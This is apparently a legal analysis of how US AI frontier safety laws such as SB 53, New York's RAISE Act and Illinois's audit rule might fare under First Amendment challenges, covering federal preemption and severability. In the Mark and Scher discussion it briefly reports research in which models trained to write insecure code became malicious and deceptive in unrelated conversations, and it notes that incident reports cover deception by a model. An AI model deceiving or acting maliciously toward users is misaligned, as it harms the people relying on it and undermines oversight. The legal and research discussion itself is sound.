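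In March 2026 the White House published its outline for legislation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the White House's position is that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or punish developers for other people's unlawful use of their products. The limit on punishing developers would rule out much of what SB 1047 tried to do.

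The most detailed proposal so far came from Congress in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

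The audits and penalties go beyond those in any of the three state laws. A federal law would avoid the complaint that one state is regulating the whole country's AI industry, but its First Amendment problems might be slightly worse. A developer could probably challenge it in Washington, D.C., where the federal appeals court has limited *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels. The Justice Department would normally defend the compelled safety disclosures, and its opponents would quote Executive Order 14365.

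The federal government has also restricted models directly. In June 2026 it imposed export controls, lifted by the end of the month, that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No state frontier law lets officials do this. The controls resembled the export rules in *Bernstein*, but a speech claim would have been weaker than Bernstein's because Anthropic was selling access to models on its own servers, not publishing their weights. Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, invites developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Because participation is voluntary, the order compels no speech.

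Mondaq's August edition reported that the Obernolte and Trahan draft had stalled because of opposition to overriding state laws. In November, Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that voters gave Democrats a mandate to act on AI, but that it is unclear what they will do with it. The new Congress meets in January 2027, the month the RAISE Act takes effect.

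## Whether disclosure duties are easier to attack than safety duties

A developer could bring a speech challenge to the disclosure duties in the three state frontier laws more easily than it could have challenged SB 1047's ban on risky releases, though it would not necessarily be more likely to win. A company that must publish a document about its models can show at once that the state is regulating its speech. To challenge a ban on releasing a model, it would first have to persuade a judge that weights or outputs are speech, and no court is known to have held that weights are.

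SB 1047 already imposed disclosure duties as well as safety duties, and a challenger could have raised a compelled-speech objection to the protocol and audit report it required developers to publish. The later laws therefore did not simply replace safety duties with disclosure duties. They require more documents that a challenger could object to, but a challenger can no longer argue that the state is stopping publication.

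### Why disclosure may be more exposed, and why it may not

A duty to address the public directly generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Stolfi*, the drug-price case. A state defending a requirement to publish a framework therefore has to argue for a more lenient test. A release ban might avoid strict scrutiny altogether, because the state would need only a rational basis for it if the judge agreed with Salib and colleagues that model weights are not expression.

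Disclosure duties probably also attract better plaintiffs. Every large developer must publish a framework, so any of them could sue without admitting anything bad about its products. A developer contesting SB 1047's ban as applied to it would probably have had to ask a judge to let it release a model that had done badly in safety tests.

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026) that legislators choose disclosure when a ban would be costly and inaction unpopular, because companies do the work and the costs stay hidden. If he is right, legislatures will require disclosure where they would never pass a ban, and courts have more reason to check disclosure duties.

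The main argument on the other side is that disclosure duties don't stop anyone from publishing a model. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. A developer that loses a challenge to the framework duty has to post an extra document, while losing a challenge to SB 1047's ban might have prevented it from releasing its model at all.

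The Supreme Court has long distinguished between requiring disclosure and forbidding speech. In *Zauderer* it reasoned that making advertisers say more intrudes on their interests much less than forbidding them to speak. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) it struck down a ban on corporate spending on election messages but, by eight votes to one, upheld rules that made sponsors identify themselves and report their spending. Election disclosure has its own test, so *Citizens United* would not settle a dispute over SB 53, but it shows that a disclosure rule can survive when a ban on the same speech fails.

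The legal scholar Robert Post, whom Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes, goes further and argues that the First Amendment protects commercial speech for the sake of the people who receive accurate information, so a law that gives them more of it serves the Amendment. Morgan starts from the speaker's right to stay silent and would reject Post's premise.

Whether disclosure duties are easier to attack than safety duties depends on how courts classify model weights and outputs. If neither is speech, a safety duty is nearly immune from a First Amendment challenge, but a disclosure duty is still open to one. If outputs are fully protected, as TechFreedom argues, a ban on releasing a model would be much harder to defend than a requirement to report on it.

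### How each duty would probably fare

No court has ruled on any of these duties, so the tests in the table are inferences from cases about other laws.

| Duty | Does it regulate speech? | Test that probably applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | *Central Hudson*, or strict scrutiny if the framework is not commercial speech |
| Follow the framework | Mostly conduct | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny if weights are speech |
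| Publish a transparency report | Yes | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| Report incidents to the state | Yes, but only to officials | *Central Hudson* or something more lenient |
| File confidential risk summaries | Yes, but only to officials | Anything from rational basis to strict scrutiny |
| Submit to an audit (Illinois) | The published summary does; the inspection does not | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* for the summary |
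| Make no misleading statements | Yes | No protection for misleading commercial speech; a strict test for other speech |
| Safeguard or withhold a dangerous model (SB 1047) | Disputed | Anything from rational basis to strict scrutiny |

The duty to follow a framework punishes conduct, such as releasing a model without the safeguards the developer promised. The state's interest is in making published commitments reliable. A developer could object that the duty discourages it from promising much.

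A transparency report consists mostly of plain facts about a product, and the state can argue that buyers need them. A large developer's summary of its catastrophic risk assessments is the part most open to attack.

Incident reports resemble the reports that medical device makers send to federal regulators. They mostly describe events that have already happened, and the state needs them in order to respond to emergencies. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, California will publish only anonymised, aggregated information from them, in yearly reports starting in January 2027. The incident category most vulnerable to challenge is deception by a model, because deciding whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk requires a prediction.

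Confidential risk summaries are harder to classify. Secrecy makes them less burdensome, but it also weakens the argument that they are commercial speech, because customers can't use a document they never see to choose a product. If courts adopted PhRMA's presumption of strict scrutiny for noncommercial reports, the confidential summaries could be more vulnerable to challenge than the published ones.

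The closest precedent against the state is *NetChoice*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement for confidential reports on risks to children. In *Stolfi*, Judge Koh cited a precedent more helpful to the state, *American Target Advertising v. Giani* (2000). Utah had required fundraising consultants to file documents with the state, including evidence that any flat fees they charged were reasonable. The Tenth Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny and found those requirements narrowly tailored to preventing fraud. For AI, the state's best argument is that outsiders have no other way to learn about dangers from models that a company uses only internally.

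Illinois's audit requirement raises a speech problem when the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings, which may include criticism the developer rejects. The auditor's inspection of documents does not raise that problem, because it does not make the company say anything. The duty to publish the summary is more like the notices in *NIFLA* than the framework duty is, because the conclusions are someone else's. Illinois could reply that public companies also publish their auditors' opinions, and that a developer is free to answer its auditor. The state's interest is in checking whether published safety claims are true. The law would have been easier to defend if the state had published the findings itself, as *Riley* suggests a state may do.

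The ban on misleading statements restricts speech instead of compelling it. Preventing deception is a traditional reason to regulate business, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the ban is secure for claims in sales material. It is less secure for a newspaper article in which a chief executive dismisses the risk of catastrophe. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without settling the question. Outside commercial speech, a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith makes a successful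 challenge to the ban less likely.

SB 1047's duties to safeguard a model and to withhold a dangerous one could have faced almost any level of First Amendment scrutiny, depending on whether a judge saw them as a product safety rule, a limit on what weights can do, or a limit on weapons advice. The state has a strong interest in preventing mass deaths, but the duties would have been hardest to defend for open-weight models. A duty only to test models would have been much easier to defend, since testing does not stop a developer from publishing anything.

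### The framework duty under three tests

Suppose a developer's framework states that the company tests whether every new model could help someone with biological weapons, and that it treats a model as dangerous if a novice could use it to do work that normally takes an expert. A year later the company raises that threshold and publishes a justification, as SB 53 requires for a material change.

A judge in California would first ask whether the framework is commercial speech. A framework is less like the drug reports in *Stolfi* than a transparency report is, because it covers the whole company instead of one product. California would respond by citing *Sanchez*, in which the court treated facts about a company's own operations as commercial speech. California probably has the slightly better argument within the Ninth Circuit.

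Under *Zauderer*, the statement about testing is the easiest to defend. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a disclosure was literally true, and this one is true if the company runs the tests. The threshold is harder to defend because it reflects an opinion about what is dangerous, although the company's use of it is a fact. The justification is the hardest to defend because *X Corp.* gave a platform's reasons for its policies more protection than the policies themselves. *Stolfi* partly helps California because it treated a company's reasons for a price increase as facts, but the court added in a footnote that revealing internal strategy might affect whether a disclosure is "purely factual".

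The rest of the test favours the state. Preventing catastrophes is a substantial interest, and requiring developers to describe their precautions is reasonably related to it. The burden is modest because most large developers already publish such documents, and developers may redact their secrets. A framework on its own web page also takes no space from the company's other speech, unlike the warning San Francisco required on soft-drink advertisements. On this analysis, the descriptions of tests and safeguards would probably pass, while the thresholds and justifications might need to meet a stricter test.

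Under *Central Hudson*, California would have to show that the disclosure duty directly advances its interest, but not that the framework is uncontroversial. If the state claimed that frameworks prevent attacks, it would need evidence for that claim, and nobody has any. It would do better to argue, as Oregon did, that outsiders lack information they need. Here, they would need it to compare developers' precautions and check whether a company keeps its promises.

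The developer could reply that California should collect the frameworks and publish them itself. The framework duty would probably still survive. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a restriction on commercial speech needs only a reasonable fit with its purpose and does not have to be the least restrictive option. The duty also lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds.

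The developer's reply is much more damaging under strict scrutiny, because the state must show that no less restrictive measure would work. Large developers already send California confidential risk summaries, so the state could collect frameworks confidentially too. A challenger would also point out that a startup with a dangerous model but less than $500 million in revenue need not publish a framework.

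California could cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. The Court said a law must be narrowly tailored but not "perfectly tailored". The state could also argue that outside experts may notice flaws in a framework that officials would miss. Even so, a court would more likely strike down the duty than uphold it.

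PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, one question is whether a reporting requirement is subject to intermediate scrutiny, and survives it, as long as it aims to correct "information asymmetries" that are "product-specific". A ruling for PhRMA would weaken the state's best precedent for treating company reports as commercial speech.

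On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court, for the government's views. Morgan says the Court makes about a dozen such requests a year and quotes an estimate that it hears 70 to 75 percent of those cases. He also reports that xAI filed a brief warning that a win for Oregon would let states demand any information consumers might find interesting. As of late November 2026, the Court is not known to have decided whether to hear the case.

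Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology appears to have been mistaken when it told the Ninth Circuit in July that a request to put *Stolfi* on hold was pending. The number the group cited belongs to a request for more time to file, which Justice Elena Kagan granted in January, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026).

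### What legal writers conclude

Sokhansanj and Arnold think AI transparency laws can survive First Amendment challenges if legislators draft them carefully. They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For example, they think a law that requires a developer to disclose the sources of its training data is easier to defend than one that requires it to assess the data for bias. They also warn that a badly drafted law can lead to a precedent that endangers better laws.

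They mention SB 53 and the RAISE Act only as examples and do not predict how either would fare in court. Their advice suggests that requiring developers to disclose a model's release date and describe its tests is safer from a First Amendment challenge than requiring a risk assessment based on the state's definition of catastrophe.

The climate litigation partly supports their distinction. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261's requirement to report climate risk but not SB 253's requirement to report emissions. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* inferred that the court was more worried about narrative disclosures than numerical ones. The November 2026 ruling in *Sanchez* mostly confirmed that reading, but its treatment of Scope 3 shows that a requirement to report a number can also fail if the number describes something outside the company's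 own operations.

Mark and Scher consider a federal licensing system that would require developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model, a much stronger measure than SB 1047. They work at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they support such limits. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which they compare to machine instructions.

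Mark and Scher think licensing could survive with procedural safeguards even if the First Amendment protects models. Officials would need clear standards and have to decide promptly, developers could go to court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The Supreme Court set out some of these safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Mark and Scher accept that rules on weapons instructions might face strict scrutiny. They suggest basing the required tests on the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help show that the rules are narrow.

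Mark and Scher also raise an objection to their own proposal. Training a model to behave safely may change what it says on unrelated subjects. In research they cite, models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A safety duty could similarly alter a model's answers about politics unintentionally. Mark and Scher expect a better understanding of models to reduce such effects.

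These writers disagree about how much risk a state is taking. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that even factual disclosures may not get lenient review, while Mark and Scher are fairly confident about licensing. Morgan hopes the Supreme Court will reverse *Stolfi*, which would endanger more disclosure laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that joined the brief supporting California's training-data law, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". But he feared that a loss for the state would close off "a whole avenue of public transparency".

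Hardly any of this work examines the frontier laws themselves. Salib and colleagues assessed SB 1047, but they focused on its limits on models and wrote before the final amendments. Mark and Scher discuss licensing in general, and the disclosure laws Mei lists concern bots and deepfakes. No known law-review article assesses SB 53 or the RAISE Act duty by duty.

### What would remain if one duty fell

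A developer could defeat one duty without invalidating the whole law. If a statute is severable, courts can strike down part of it and leave the rest in force. Federal courts apply state law to decide whether a state statute is severable. In California, the remaining text must make grammatical sense, work by itself, and be something the legislature would have passed without the invalid part. New York courts ask mainly whether the legislature would have wanted the rest enforced, and Illinois has a general statute that favours keeping whatever can still operate.

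Several other provisions of SB 53 depend on the framework duty, which Mayer Brown (2025) summarises as writing, implementing, complying with and publishing a framework. A court could strike down only the publication requirement, and developers would still have to write and follow their frameworks. That would be workable, but a judge might doubt that the legislature wanted unpublished frameworks in a law called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

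If courts struck down the whole framework duty, developers would have no required framework to follow, and the ban on misleading people about compliance would cover little. Incident reports, confidential risk summaries, whistleblower protection and the factual parts of the transparency report could continue. New York would keep its requirement to file a disclosure statement and much the same duties, apart from whistleblower protection. Illinois's audit would lose most of its purpose, because the auditor mainly checks whether a developer has kept its published commitments. If courts struck down only the audit, Illinois would still have a law much like California's.

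Losing its publication duties would have weakened SB 1047 less than it would weaken the later state laws. Developers would still have had to write a safety protocol, test their models, take reasonable care and withhold a dangerous model. If a court had instead struck down the ban on releasing dangerous models, the testing and disclosure duties could have continued.

State lawyers also have to raise severability in time. In the drug-price case, PhRMA's arguments concerned only the duty to explain price increases, but the trial judge struck down Oregon's entire reporting requirement. He ruled that the state had given up severability by not raising it in its brief opposing PhRMA's motion. The Ninth Circuit later upheld the whole requirement.

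In the climate case, Judge Nguyen asked whether the trial court should consider severing the Scope 3 duty if the appeals court had concerns about it, and California's lawyer agreed that it should, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The November ruling divided the law along that line. A court hearing a challenge to SB 53 could likewise block the duty to publish risk assessments while leaving the duty to report incidents in place.
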